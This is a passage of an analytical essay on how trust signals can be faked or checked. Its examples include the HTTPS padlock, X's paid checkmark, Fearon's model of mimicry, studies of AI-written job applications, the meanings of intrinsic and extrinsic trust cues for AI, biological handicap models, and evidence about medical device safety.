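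If we use that 95% as a rough stand-in for the share of honest sites with a padlock, and 74% as the share of phishing sites with one, then seeing a padlock multiplied the odds that a site was honest by only about 1.3. A missing padlock was more informative. It divided those odds by about five, because about 26% of phishing sites lacked a padlock, compared with 5% of honest sites.

In 2019, the FBI warned the public, "Do not trust a website just because it has a lock icon" (iTnews Asia, *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*). Nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS by 2023, when Google announced in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* that Chrome would replace the icon. Google had redesigned it in 2016 because many users misunderstood it, but in the company's 2021 research only 11% of participants knew precisely what it meant. Since version 117, released in 2023, Chrome has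 instead shown a "tune" icon, which people associate with settings and which doesn't suggest that a site is trustworthy.

Free certificates were still good for users overall. Encryption protects their data whether or not they understand the icon, and Google could replace the icon with a less misleading one.

### The blue checkmark

Twitter, now called X, introduced its blue checkmark in 2009 after well-known people complained about impostors. The company gave the checkmark to accounts of public interest after confirming who ran them. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, it began giving the same checkmark to anyone who paid $8 a month. Within days, an impostor with a checkmark used the name of the drug maker Eli Lilly to announce that insulin was free. Eli Lilly had to deny it, and Twitter suspended checkmark sales for about a month.

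The price did little to stop impostors, because it was the same for everyone and small compared with what a successful hoax could achieve. The identity check had made the checkmark reliable, but paying customers no longer had to pass it. A paid checkmark looked just like an earned one at a glance, so impostors benefited from the trust built up over 13 years of checks.

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One of the three grounds was X's checkmark, and the others were faults in its advertising archive and obstacles to researchers seeking access to public data. The law doesn't require platforms to verify their users, but it forbids them to claim falsely that they have. The Commission found that X did this by selling "verified" status without meaningfully checking who was behind an account.

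The Commission gave X 60 working days to say how it would correct the checkmark. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called the fine an attack on all American technology platforms. In principle, X could remove the deception by resuming identity checks or by changing the symbol so that people stop reading the old meaning into it, as Google did with the padlock.

### How mimicry and checking depend on each other

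Mimicry and checking keep each other in balance. In *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, the political scientist James Fearon compares this to bluffing and calling in poker, and his full model shows how the balance shifts with the stakes.

In Fearon's model, some people have a valued property, such as being old enough to buy alcohol, and the others can pretend to have it. Pretending takes some effort, which varies from person to person. The target, such as a shop, can either accept a claim or check it. A check costs the target $d$, and a mimic passes it with probability $p$. Each mimic who gets through costs the target $l$. The mimic gains $v$ by getting through and loses $c$ if the check exposes the pretence. Checking is worthwhile for the target once the share of mimics among the people who show the signal exceeds

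$$\beta^* = \frac{d}{l(1-p)}.$$

When the target checks only some claims, the share of mimics settles at this level. Neither $v$ nor $c$ appears in the formula, so the mimics' preferences affect only how often the target checks.

The stakes often rise for both sides together because the mimic gains what the target loses. The table shows the effect of varying the stakes, starting from the values that one of Fearon's simulations uses for stakes of 1. Out of 1,000 people, 400 lack the property. The target loses 0.1 by checking, which catches half of the mimics, and an exposed mimic loses 5. The effort of pretending is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

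| Stakes ($v$ and $l$) | People who pretend, out of 400 | Share of claims the target checks | Chance that a mimic gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 150 | 21% | 90% |
| 2 | 67 | 52% | 74% |
| 4 | 32 | 87% | 56% |
| 6 | 200 | 100% | 50% |

When the stakes are 0.5, mimics do too little damage to justify any checks. Between 1 and 4, higher stakes make the target more vigilant and mimicry rarer. When the stakes reach 6, getting through is so valuable that half the potential mimics try it even though they are certain to face a check. High stakes therefore coincide with little mimicry only as long as the certainty of a check would deter potential mimics.

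Fearon applies this to genocide, where a victim whom the killers will probably find anyway has little to lose by trying to pass as someone else, which would suggest a lot of mimicry. But the political scientist David Laitin collected evidence that few Tutsis tried to pass as Hutus in Rwanda in 1994. Official identity cards named each person's group and villagers knew their neighbours, so an attempt would very likely fail, and hiding or relying on friends could seem better. Fearon warns that nobody knows the actual rates of mimicry well.

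A person or business that would otherwise check only some claims does better by committing to check them all, provided the commitment requires few resources. Fewer people then make false claims. But because most checks will find nothing false, whoever carries them out will be tempted to skip them. This is why a shop may want a strict rule that its clerks ask every customer for identification, even though each clerk would rather avoid the awkwardness.

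Fearon assumes in his model that targets know how good they are at spotting mimics. He thinks this may be his strongest assumption, because a successful mimic usually leaves no trace. Targets who remember only the mimics they caught will overrate their own skill and check too little.

In this model, halving the effort of pretending when the stakes are 1 leaves the number of mimics at 150, but the target checks 27% of claims instead of 21%. If mimics also became harder to detect, so that a check caught only a fifth of them, checking would no longer be worthwhile and all 400 would pretend. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made written applications easier to fake and harder to check.

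### Job applications after ChatGPT

Tailoring an application to a job used to take time, so employers could treat a tailored application as a sign of ability and interest. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measures what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short tasks and freelancers apply with a written proposal and a price. It compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, using data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. In April 2023, the website added its own tool that writes a proposal in one click, and employers cannot see who has used it.

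Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it engaged with the job description. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job and submitting the application, excluding times under 4 seconds or over 12 minutes. This measure is rough, since a worker may have spent part of that time on something else. Before ChatGPT, the average was only about a minute and a half.

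Tailoring was still informative before ChatGPT. The same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when they spent more time on it, and workers who had spent more time were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. A tailoring score one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) higher raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as a price cut of $25.67. Good English and general claims of experience had no clear value to employers.

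By the spring and summer of 2024, the value of the same relative improvement had fallen to $14.85. Proposals written with the website's tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and the ones that took longer scored lower. Scores varied more than before, but tailoring no longer predicted a five-star result, while time spent still did. The comparison of five-star results rests on only 1,659 hires, but it suggests that diligent workers were still the better choice and that employers could no longer recognise them by their proposals.

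To estimate who loses from this, Galdin and Silbert built a version of Spence's model in which abler workers find it easier to write a good proposal. They fitted it to the data from before ChatGPT and simulated the same market without proposals. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. Without proposals, price matters more, and abler workers tend to have higher costs, so they cannot bid as low. Reputation and other visible characteristics are a poor substitute for proposals because they explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Average wages fell by 5%, while employers were about as well off as before, because lower prices made up for hiring less able workers.

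These figures are for a market where proposals carry no information, so they probably overstate the loss up to 2024, when employers still gave tailoring some weight. They also depend on the model's assumptions, because Galdin and Silbert had to infer ability from workers' effort and prices.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the website's writing tool using more than 5 million applications from January to September 2023. Only members with certain paid plans could use the tool, so the study could compare workers with and without access. Access made letters more tailored, especially for workers who used to write generic ones. After the launch, the link between tailored letters and employer replies weakened by 52%.

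The link weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some letters in the second group may have been written with ChatGPT, whose use the website cannot observe. But people who wrote their own letters very likely lost part of the reward for doing so, because employers could not reliably tell their work from the tool's. Employers who had recently hired on the website discounted tailored letters by 51%, compared with 29% for other employers.

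Employers also began to rely more on reputation. The link between reputation and replies grew 22% stronger, which favours established workers over beginners, who have no record. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall hiring rate or in wages. The unchanged hiring rate is compatible with the main result of Galdin and Silbert's simulation, which concerns who gets the jobs rather than how many there are. But the simulated fall in wages did not appear in these first five months.

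*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments on how recruiters respond to applicants' use of language models. The models improved cover letters, particularly those of weaker applicants, but did not bring applicants more interviews, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models valued good letters written by people more.

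A signal can remain useful even when the sender has help with writing. Cui and colleagues cite a study by Emma Wiles and co-authors in which a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar improved job seekers' chances of finding work without making employers less satisfied. Galdin and Silbert suggest that the effect depends on the sender's purpose. Easier writing can benefit both sides when applicants want to tell employers what kind of work they prefer. It does harm when many applicants compete for one job and each wants to look like the best candidate.

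The average job on Freelancer.com also attracted more applications after ChatGPT's release, 63 compared with 29 before. Employers receive "around 60 applications within a few minutes", Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. For a task that pays $100, examining every applicant carefully could easily cost more than it saves.

### The student essay

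Teachers have the same problem. Rosenstock points out that professors could once accept an essay as fair evidence of what a student had learned. Their instructions required only a text that met certain criteria, though they thought they were asking students to engage with a question. This worked as long as students had to learn the material to write such a text. Now they can paste the question into ChatGPT instead.

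Rosenstock describes three possible fixes. Teachers can enforce the rules through surveillance or audits. They can redesign the assignment so that students must learn something to do well, even if they use ChatGPT. Or they can help students care more about learning and less about the grade. She tries to change students' motives in her own teaching, but finds redesign more realistic, though difficult. She calls surveillance a dangerous stopgap that turns students into adversaries.

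She ranks the repairs differently for companies that develop AI. Changing their values is worthwhile but nearly impossible to pursue directly, and rules that rely only on punishment lead companies to search endlessly for loopholes. She therefore recommends changing what others demand of companies so that behaving well is the most rational way to meet those demands.

Fearon's model supports her doubts about surveillance, which works only if checks catch enough mimics to justify the effort. Cui and colleagues describe current tools for detecting AI-written text as error-prone and unreliable, and a false alarm harms an honest student. Redesigning assignments can instead make faking harder than honest work again. For example, students who have to defend their essays in conversation need little extra preparation if they understand the material, but must learn it first if they don't.

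As Galdin and Silbert suggest, employers can do something similar by hiring several people for short trial jobs and judging their work. A trial is harder to fake than a letter, but it costs the employer far more than reading one, so some of the effort applicants save on writing comes at employers' expense.

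## What "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" mean when said of trust cues

Researchers who study trust in AI often call evidence about reasoning "intrinsic" and evidence about results "extrinsic". A student who defends an essay in conversation gives intrinsic evidence by showing how they reached their conclusions. A freelancer's trial job is extrinsic evidence because it shows whether the work comes out right. The two words have several other meanings in the same literature, so the claim that intrinsic cues are better can be true in one sense and false in another.

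### Trust in a stated contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) introduced the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic trust in AI. In the paper's sense, a user can trust a model only if the user sees a risk in relying on it. For example, a loan officer who uses an AI model to score applicants can trust the model only if a wrong score would do harm, for instance because the applicant defaults, and the officer knows that scores can be wrong.

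They build on Katherine Hawley's view that trust involves a commitment, and hold that trusting an AI model always means trusting it to keep some contract, an explicit or implicit agreement about what it will do. For example, a model can keep a contract not to discriminate by race but break one to protect private data.

Jacovi and Miller want the contract spelled out, because even "the model is correct" is ambiguous. Imagine a model that sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks and is right half the time, like a coin toss. Nobody should trust it to be right in general. Now suppose an explanation shows that it is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, and that the two groups are equally large. (The example is theirs, with invented figures added.) The model's overall accuracy is still 50%, but a loan officer can use it for salaried applicants and disregard it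 for the rest. Jacovi and Miller conclude that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

On this definition, a model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep the contract. A person or a company would also have to be willing to keep it.

### Warranted trust and a test for it

Trustworthiness causes warranted trust, so someone could in principle change that trust by changing the model's ability to keep the contract. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both better models and more polished screen designs, so a polished design often accompanies good predictions. But a user won over by the design would trust the system just as much if someone put a worse model behind it. That trust is unwarranted, although it may turn out well if the model happens to be good.

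Such correlations are also easy to exploit. In the late 1990s, online shops were struggling to attract customers, so designers wrote guidelines for making websites look trustworthy. By 2010, phishing scammers were using the same guidelines, according to *Ignore These At Your Peril* (Sasse, 2010).

The causal definition suggests an experiment in three steps:

1. Measure how much users trust the model.
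2. Change its real trustworthiness, for example by impairing it or by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Suppose nurses rate their trust in a diagnostic tool at 7 out of 10, and researchers then cut its accuracy from 95% to 70%. If the rating drops to 4 after a week of use, much of the original trust depended on accuracy, but if it stays at 7, the trust came from something else.

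Participants must also depend on the model and have something to lose, so asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task reveals little. Jacovi and Miller examined seven collections of language tasks that researchers use to study explanations. Only two or three involved a task that takes people long enough that they would want help and where a wrong answer could do harm.

The experiment can miss a weakness in the buyer's trust when cues can be faked. Suppose a buyer trusts any kettle with a safety mark. If the testing body would refuse the mark to a worse kettle, the buyer's trust in a genuinely marked kettle is warranted. But the buyer would trust a forged mark just as much, and that trust would be unwarranted. An experiment without forgeries cannot reveal this. To find the weakness, researchers would have to make the product worse while someone tries hard to keep the mark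 on it.

### Reasoning and results as sources of trust

Jacovi and Miller say that intrinsic trust comes from how a model reaches its decisions. Their example is a doctor who seems more trustworthy because they cite respectable studies to justify what they say. Users gain intrinsic trust only if they understand the model's true reasoning and it matches their existing idea of sound reasoning. A layperson can easily follow a small decision tree that diagnoses a disease through a series of simple questions, but if they don't know how to diagnose the disease, they can't judge whether those are the right questions.

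Users need only modest beliefs about sound reasoning. A patient need not understand the studies if they know that the studies are respectable and support the doctor's claims. Someone checking a program that classifies texts may know only that the number of commas should make no difference. If they find that the program ignores commas, they have a small reason to trust it.

Learning how a model reasons can also lower trust, and should if the reasoning is bad. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, report that many studies assume explanations increase trust, but experiments have given mixed results. One possible reason is that some explanations revealed problems users would otherwise have missed, in which case a drop in trust may mean the explanation worked.

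Extrinsic trust comes from a model's behaviour. Jacovi and Miller compare it to trust in a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses, or a degree from a school known for rigorous exams. Patients see the effects of the doctor's competence without seeing how the doctor thinks. They are therefore trusting an evaluation, and their trust is warranted only if the doctor is competent and an incompetent doctor would fail the evaluation.

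An AI model can earn extrinsic trust in three main ways. Experts can vouch for it to people who cannot judge it themselves. It can perform well in actual use, which is the most realistic evidence, although nobody controls which cases come up and the right answers may remain unknown. Or it can do well on a test set, a collection of examples with known answers. Test sets usually differ from real cases, but people can design them to test a particular contract, for example by comparing a model's errors for people of different races.

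A good test result can still mislead if conditions have since changed or if the score measures something other than the contract. No model can satisfy every formal definition of fairness, so a model that passes a test for one may fail a test for another.

Jacovi and Miller do not rank one kind of trust above the other. Sound reasoning makes a model trustworthy, and a trustworthy model gets good results, so either the reasoning or the results can lead to warranted trust. When a specialist examines a model's reasoning, the same inspection can give the specialist intrinsic evidence and give extrinsic evidence to a patient who takes the specialist's word.

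### A test score with two labels

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, classify trust cues by their source. Model-intrinsic cues come directly from the model or its development, and include its outputs, its explanations and measurements of its performance. Model-extrinsic cues come from social or institutional processes outside development, such as user reviews, audit records and government oversight. A test score is intrinsic for Liao and Sundar because the model generated it, but extrinsic for Jacovi and Miller because it shows results rather than reasoning.

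The word "warranted" also changes meaning, since Jacovi and Miller apply it to a user's trust and Liao and Sundar apply it to cues. Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the developer uses it truthfully, if it reflects the model's ability, purpose or way of working, and if it leads the intended users to trust the model about as much as they should. The last condition is a matter of degree. For example, showing a model's accuracy may bring users' trust closer to the right level than showing only its predictions, even if it doesn't get trust exactly right. Because Liao and Sundar treat truthfulness as a problem of incentives, they also favour cues that take substantial resources to produce.

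A third division concerns the reasons people and companies have for behaving well. Sasse's advice to designers draws on a framework for online trust that she developed in 2005 with Jens Riegelsberger and John McCarthy. They separated a party's intrinsic properties, which are ability, benevolence and internalized norms, from the contextual properties of its situation. Contextual properties give even a selfish party a motive to behave well, because it expects further dealings, others will hear about what it does, or an institution will enforce the rules.

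An online shop owner who would be ashamed to cheat has an intrinsic reason to deliver. An owner who fears bad reviews has a contextual reason, which may disappear if they decide to close the business next month. This division concerns what makes someone trustworthy, so it is compatible with the other two, which sort evidence. For example, a test score can show ability, an intrinsic property, whether an outsider or the developer ran the test.

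### Closeness to actual trustworthiness

Rosenstock takes the terms from Jacovi but gives them yet another meaning. For her, intrinsic trust comes from mechanisms closely tied to underlying trustworthiness, and extrinsic trust comes from features that could in principle exist without it. She regards the distinction as a continuum, like fakeability, and puts expert testimony and scores on particular test sets towards the extrinsic end.

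Rosenstock's definition can change which of two cues counts as more intrinsic. Suppose later laboratory results have confirmed 980 of one doctor's 1,000 diagnoses, a record that would be very hard to achieve without being good at diagnosis. Another doctor settles on a diagnosis in a few seconds and then looks for studies to cite in support. Jacovi and Miller would class the record as extrinsic, while the citations look like intrinsic evidence. On Rosenstock's definition, the record should be closer to the intrinsic end than the citations, because it is more strongly tied to competence.

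Jacovi and Miller could reply that the citations do not reveal the doctor's true reasoning, so a patient who believes them does not have intrinsic trust as they define it. This is correct, but it doesn't help the patient, who sees only the citations and cannot tell whether the doctor consulted them before or after deciding. Requiring true reasoning excludes false explanations as a source of intrinsic trust, but it doesn't make any given explanation more likely to be true.

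Rosenstock prefers evidence about reasoning for a separate reason. She adopts Karen Jones's account of trustworthiness, on which a trustworthy party is competent and treats the fact that someone is counting on it as a compelling reason to act as expected. Past performance can show competence, but it is weaker evidence of why the party acted, since a company may have treated its customers well only because doing so was profitable. She therefore suggests that work on explainable AI may help detect whether a system gives people's reliance on it the right role in its reasoning.

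### Three separate questions

People may call a trust cue intrinsic based on any of three criteria. The first is where the evidence comes from, such as the model's developer or an outsider. The second is whether the evidence shows how the model makes decisions or how those decisions turn out. The third is how easily the same evidence could exist if the model were not trustworthy.

| Evidence about a diagnostic AI | Where it comes from | What it shows | How a poor system could have it |
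|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the developer's own test | Developer | Results | The developer chooses easy cases |
| Score on a hospital's secret test | Outsider | Results | The hospital's patients are unlike the system's future patients |
| Explanation next to each diagnosis | Model | Reasoning, if the explanation is accurate | The explanation differs from how the model really decides |
| Specialist's report on how the system decides | Outsider | Reasoning, for readers who can follow it | The specialist overlooks a flaw |
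| Patients' reviews | Outsider | Results | The developer buys favourable reviews |

Only the explanation here is intrinsic both in where it comes from and in what it appears to show, but that alone does not make it harder to fake than the hospital's score. Likewise, the specialist's report and the reviews both come from outsiders, but a developer can buy reviews much more easily than it can fool a careful specialist.

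Only the last column directly concerns the share of untrustworthy senders who can show a signal, but the other two help in estimating it. Developers have a motive to make their own products look good, so a cue they control deserves a closer look. Accurate evidence about a system's reasoning can reveal how it would behave in situations that no test has covered.

### Why people miss or misread good cues

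A cue can be closely tied to trustworthiness and still fail to inform anyone. The Trustworthiness Assessment Model, proposed by Schlicker, Baum and colleagues in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025), describes how this happens. They adapted it from psychological theories of how people judge one another's hidden qualities from visible signs.

In the model, the accuracy of a user's judgement depends on whether cues are relevant, meaning that they go along with actual trustworthiness, and whether they are available to the user. The user must also detect the cues and give them the right weight. Schlicker and colleagues call this weighting utilization. A human-like appearance often raises trust but has little relevance, since a developer can add it to any system. The quality of a model's training data is relevant but often unavailable. If the developer publishes information about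 it behind a faint hyperlink, users may not detect it.

Losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose a manual correctly warns that a diagnostic tool is unreliable for children. If 300 of the tool's 1,000 users open the manual, 100 of those notice the warning, and 50 understand it, the warning has informed 5% of users.

Mistakes in utilization are common too. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which laypeople's views of a system depended more on a few experiences of their own than on large-scale tests. A few experiences can make a system look better or worse than it is. If errors are independent, a system that is right 80% of the time will get every answer right in about one of every nine ten-question trials, while a system that is right 95% of the time will make at least one mistake in about 40% of them. Early mistakes also damage people's view of a system more than later ones do.

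Users may also rely on what Liao and Sundar call an "explainability heuristic", judging a system to be capable because it gives explanations, without considering their content. Liao and Sundar argue that people are more likely to use such shortcuts when they lack the knowledge, time or motivation to examine the evidence. An empty explanation can then have the same effect as a sound one, so a mimic only needs to supply something that looks like an explanation.

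Two people can read a cue correctly and still reach different conclusions. Schlicker and colleagues define actual trustworthiness relative to what a user needs, so a tool with 85% accuracy may be good enough for a novice but not for an expert who does better alone. A tool may also work better for some users than others. In one of their examples, a system recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin, and two users, one with light skin and one with dark, both want at least 90%. If nine-tenths of the test images showed light skin, the overall score would be 93.5%. The user with dark skin could find that figure, understand it and still trust a tool that falls well short of their standard.

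Schlicker and colleagues call a cue primary if it comes straight from the system and secondary if it comes from another person's or organisation's assessment. Much of the evidence that reaches users is secondary. Secondary cues save effort, and most people could not evaluate an AI system without them, but they can be fraudulent, like the data in Volkswagen's emissions scandal, or wrong because the assessor made a mistake.

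Even a true secondary cue can leave out what the receiver most needs to know. A designer may report a tool's accuracy but not its recall, the share of actual cases that it finds. If 1% of patients have a disease, a tool that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate but has a recall of zero. Assessors also apply their own standards, and receivers may wrongly assume that those standards match theirs. A hospital manager who recommends a diagnostic tool may sincerely mean that it saves money, while a doctor takes the recommendation to mean that it is safe to use on patients.

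## Why the boundary is one of degree

Rosenstock treats both fakeability and the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic trust as matters of degree. Her examples are the gazelle's leap, which is hard to fake, and the frog's bright colours, which harmless frogs do fake. But two examples don't show that there is a continuous range between them. The better argument comes from evolutionary game theory. In some of its models, signals that biologists used to put in separate classes differ only in the value of some quantity.

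### Between impossible and unprofitable

Biologists usually divide reliable signals into indexes, which low-quality senders cannot fake, and signals that they could fake only at a loss. Huttegger, Bruner and Zollman (2015), in *The handicap principle is an artifact*, argue that this division comes from the models theorists commonly use. In Spence's model of schooling, for example, anyone can get a diploma by paying for it. In a model of an index, some senders cannot produce the signal. Neither model allows for a signal that a low-quality sender can sometimes produce convincingly.

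A simple inequality covers both cases and everything between them. Suppose an attempt to fake a signal costs a mimic $c$, convinces the receiver with probability $s$, and brings the mimic $v$ if it succeeds. Faking pays only if

$$s\,v > c.$$

The chance that a mimic convinces, $s$, is 0 for an index and 1 for a signal that anyone can buy. If success is worth 10, an attempt must cost more than 10 to deter a mimic who always convinces, more than 5 to deter one who convinces half the time, and more than 0.1 to deter one who convinces once in a hundred attempts. Cutting the chance of success from 100% to 10% protects the signal as much as making it ten times as costly.

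Guilt seems to fall in the middle of this range. People trust displays of guilt to some extent, but Rosenstock and O'Connor note that guilt, unlike some emotions, has no fixed facial expression or posture that would be hard to fake. Their model of apology therefore gives fakers some chance of success.

Huttegger and colleagues conclude that cost is only one of several factors that prevent deception, and probably not the most important. Rosenstock adopts their idea that whether we notice a cost depends partly on how we describe the signal. A gazelle uses energy to leap, but it needs strong legs to escape predators anyway, so the cost is already "budgeted for". Bright colours seem more like an extra cost. She therefore describes cost and unfakeability as two ways of looking at the same incentive.

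This is right about the mimic's decision, which depends only on whether $sv$ exceeds $c$. It is less true of honest senders, because raising $c$ may burden them too, while improving the receiver's ability to spot fakes does not.

The range also has one real break, between $s = 0$ and any value above it. If $s$ is exactly 0, no prize makes faking worthwhile, but if $s$ is 0.1% and an attempt costs 1, any prize above 1,000 does. The difference matters to a receiver who guards something very valuable, but the receiver can rarely tell from experience which case applies. At a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand attempts in a row would all fail about 37% of the time.

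Applied work on trust also grades signals by how well they separate the trustworthy from impostors. *The application of Signalling Theory to health-related trust problems*, a study of herbal clinics in Ghana and Tanzania, ranks "semi-sorting signals", which some impostors still fake, above "pooling signals" such as a smile.

### How closely a trait follows quality

Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) used a different approach and also arrived at a continuum in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*. They started with traits that reflect an animal's quality for reasons unrelated to communication, and asked what happens when others begin to judge the animal by those traits.

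Consider the tails of male birds, and suppose that better males fly best with longer tails. Each male then has a best tail length even when no female is watching. In the model, this length rises with quality in a straight line:

$$n(q) = a_{\min} + \beta\,(q - q_{\min}).$$

Here $q$ is the male's quality, $a_{\min}$ is the best tail length for the worst male, and the slope $\beta$ is how much the best length increases with each unit of quality. The larger $\beta$ is, the more the tails of good and bad males differ to begin with.

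Once females favour males with longer tails, a male can gain by growing a tail that is too long for flight. His fitness is

$$w = e^{\lambda p}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-n(q))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $a$ is the length of his tail and $p$ is the quality that females infer from it. The strength of their preference is $\lambda$, and $\sigma$ measures how far a tail can depart from its best length without doing much harm.

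To find the stable amount of exaggeration, suppose that females judge correctly and that all males exceed their best length by the same amount $g$. A tail that is one unit longer then belongs to a male who is better by $1/\beta$, so females raise their estimate by that much. On a logarithmic scale, lengthening the tail slightly raises fitness at a rate of $\lambda/\beta$ through the females' response and lowers it at a rate of $g/\sigma^2$ through worse flight. These balance when

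$$g = \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{\beta}.$$

If males exaggerated less than this, a longer tail would still pay, and if they exaggerated more, a shorter one would.

This is a ceiling that good males approach, because the worst male doesn't exaggerate at all. Females recognise him as the worst in any case, so he does best with the tail that suits his flight. For males above him, the exact condition is

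$$g(q)\,A'(q) = \lambda\sigma^2,$$

where $A'(q)$ is how fast tail length rises with quality at equilibrium. Just above the worst male $g$ is close to 0, so tail length must rise very steeply there. It then settles towards the original slope $\beta$. When $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ are all 1, a male only 0.19 units better than the worst already exaggerates by half the ceiling.

When $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ are 1, the ceiling is $1/\beta$. The table also shows two losses that follow from the fitness formula for males near the ceiling.

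| Slope $\beta$ | Exaggeration that good males approach | Fitness they give up by exaggerating | Net loss to a male who copies the tail of one who is a unit better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12% | 86% |

A trait that follows quality only loosely is easier to fake, so it must be more exaggerated to stay informative. When $\beta$ is 0.5, a male needs only half a unit of extra tail to look a whole unit better. If nobody else exaggerated, the extra tail would reduce his fitness by 12% because he would fly worse, but the females' higher opinion of him would multiply it by about 2.7. Worse males would therefore grow longer tails, and better males would have to grow still longer ones to stand out, until tails became so unwieldy that another half unit did serious harm. When $\beta$ is 2, looking a unit better takes two extra units of tail, which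 would cut a male's fitness by 86% even if nobody else exaggerated, so better males have little need to grow longer tails to stand out.

Biernaskie and colleagues conclude that inconspicuous cues and extravagant handicaps are two ends of one scale, and that both are honest because faking them would do the faker more harm than good. They suggest that a barn swallow's tail was closely related to quality before it became a signal. In an earlier study, the tail length best for flight conveyed almost all the information a female would need about a male. The peacock's tail may have started as a much weaker cue. Biologists could test both hypotheses by estimating $\beta$ in several species and checking whether those with higher values have less exaggerated signals.

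Across the three signals in the table, the more honest males give up, the less a bluffer has to lose (last two columns). A receiver who ranked the signals by their extravagance would therefore put them in the wrong order. This agrees with Számadó and colleagues' finding that how much honest senders give up at equilibrium does not affect whether the signal is stable.

As $\beta$ approaches 0 in Biernaskie and colleagues' model, the ceiling on exaggeration grows without bound, but any particular male's exaggeration stays below $\sqrt{2(q-q_{\min})}$ when $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ are 1, so he never gets near the ceiling. This contradicts their statement that exaggeration grows without bound for every male above the worst. At $\beta=0$, good and bad males face identical terms, and at the supposed honest equilibrium a male does equally well with any tail in use, so he has no reason to choose the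 honest one. A harmless frog that can grow a poisonous frog's colours on the same terms is in roughly the same position.

Two features of the model limit what it can show. It assumes that females see tails perfectly, whereas real females might make many mistakes about a trait that barely varies with quality. They might then never start to use it, in which case extravagant handicaps would evolve less often than modest signals. The model's scale also runs from cues that burden the signaller little to handicaps that burden it heavily, which isn't quite the scale Rosenstock has in mind. Biernaskie and colleagues think that signals resembling an index could occur anywhere along the model's scale. The role of $\beta$ does carry over to trust. A signal is harder to fake the more a good sender and a bad one would differ in it even if nobody were judging them.

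### From a supplier's claim to a formal proof

This difference can grow in small steps as a receiver observes the same property more closely. Suppose a hospital wants to buy infusion pumps, which push a drug into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. It needs to know that a pump will never exceed the limit a nurse has set. The table lists five kinds of evidence the hospital might get.

| Evidence | What could still be false |
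|---|---|
| The supplier's claim that the pump never exceeds the limit | The claim itself, since the supplier can write the same sentence about any pump |
| A published score of 10,000 simulated infusions without an overdose | That the simulations resemble hospital use, since the supplier may have chosen easy settings or repeated the trial until it went well |
| The hospital's own test of 3,000 infusions, with settings the supplier could not know in advance | That the pump is free of rare faults and of faults that appear only under other conditions |
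| An engineer's inspection of the software | That the engineer found every mistake, or that the supplier installs the same version in the pumps it sells |
| A formal proof that the software never commands a rate above the limit | That the motor obeys the software, or that the limit is safe for the patient |

A pump supplier with a bad product can write the claim in a minute. To publish the score, the supplier must run some simulations or risk inventing them. The supplier can't choose the cases in the hospital's test, but the test is still only a sample. If none of the 3,000 infusions goes wrong, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the fault rate is below one in 1,000. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 infusions would not appear in 74% of such tests. A dishonest supplier could also program the pump to behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

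Inspection can find a rare fault that the test missed, because an engineer can spot it in the code without waiting for it to occur. But the engineer may miss it if they are tired or the program is a million lines long. A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration that covers every possible input. A computer can check each step, so the check doesn't depend on an engineer staying alert. The proof may still be for a different version of the software from the one in the pump.

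The evidence can be faked at every point in this series. It's also hard to say where it stops being about behaviour and starts being about how the pump decides, which is the line Jacovi and Miller draw between extrinsic and intrinsic trust. A device with ten on-off inputs and no memory has 1,024 possible input combinations, and a tester who tries them all knows how it will respond to any of them without opening it. With 40 inputs there are more than a trillion combinations, so a tester can try only a small fraction of them, and reading the program becomes far more useful. Testing the device and reading its program are both ways to learn how it will respond, and how much a person can learn from each depends on the device's size.

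Tests can also examine a program's reasoning. Someone could check whether the text classifier in Jacovi and Miller's example ignores commas by looking inside the program, or by adding commas to a few thousand texts and seeing whether the classifications change. Engineers who inspect software also run parts of it and watch what happens. A user who trusts the program as a result has learned something about how it works, partly from its behaviour.

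### Signals that seem impossible to fake

A critic could object that some signals don't belong on any scale, because nobody can fake them. The clearest case is a valid mathematical proof, since no amount of money or cleverness can produce one for a false statement. Some feats of computing also seem impossible to fake, such as decrypting a message without breaking the code.

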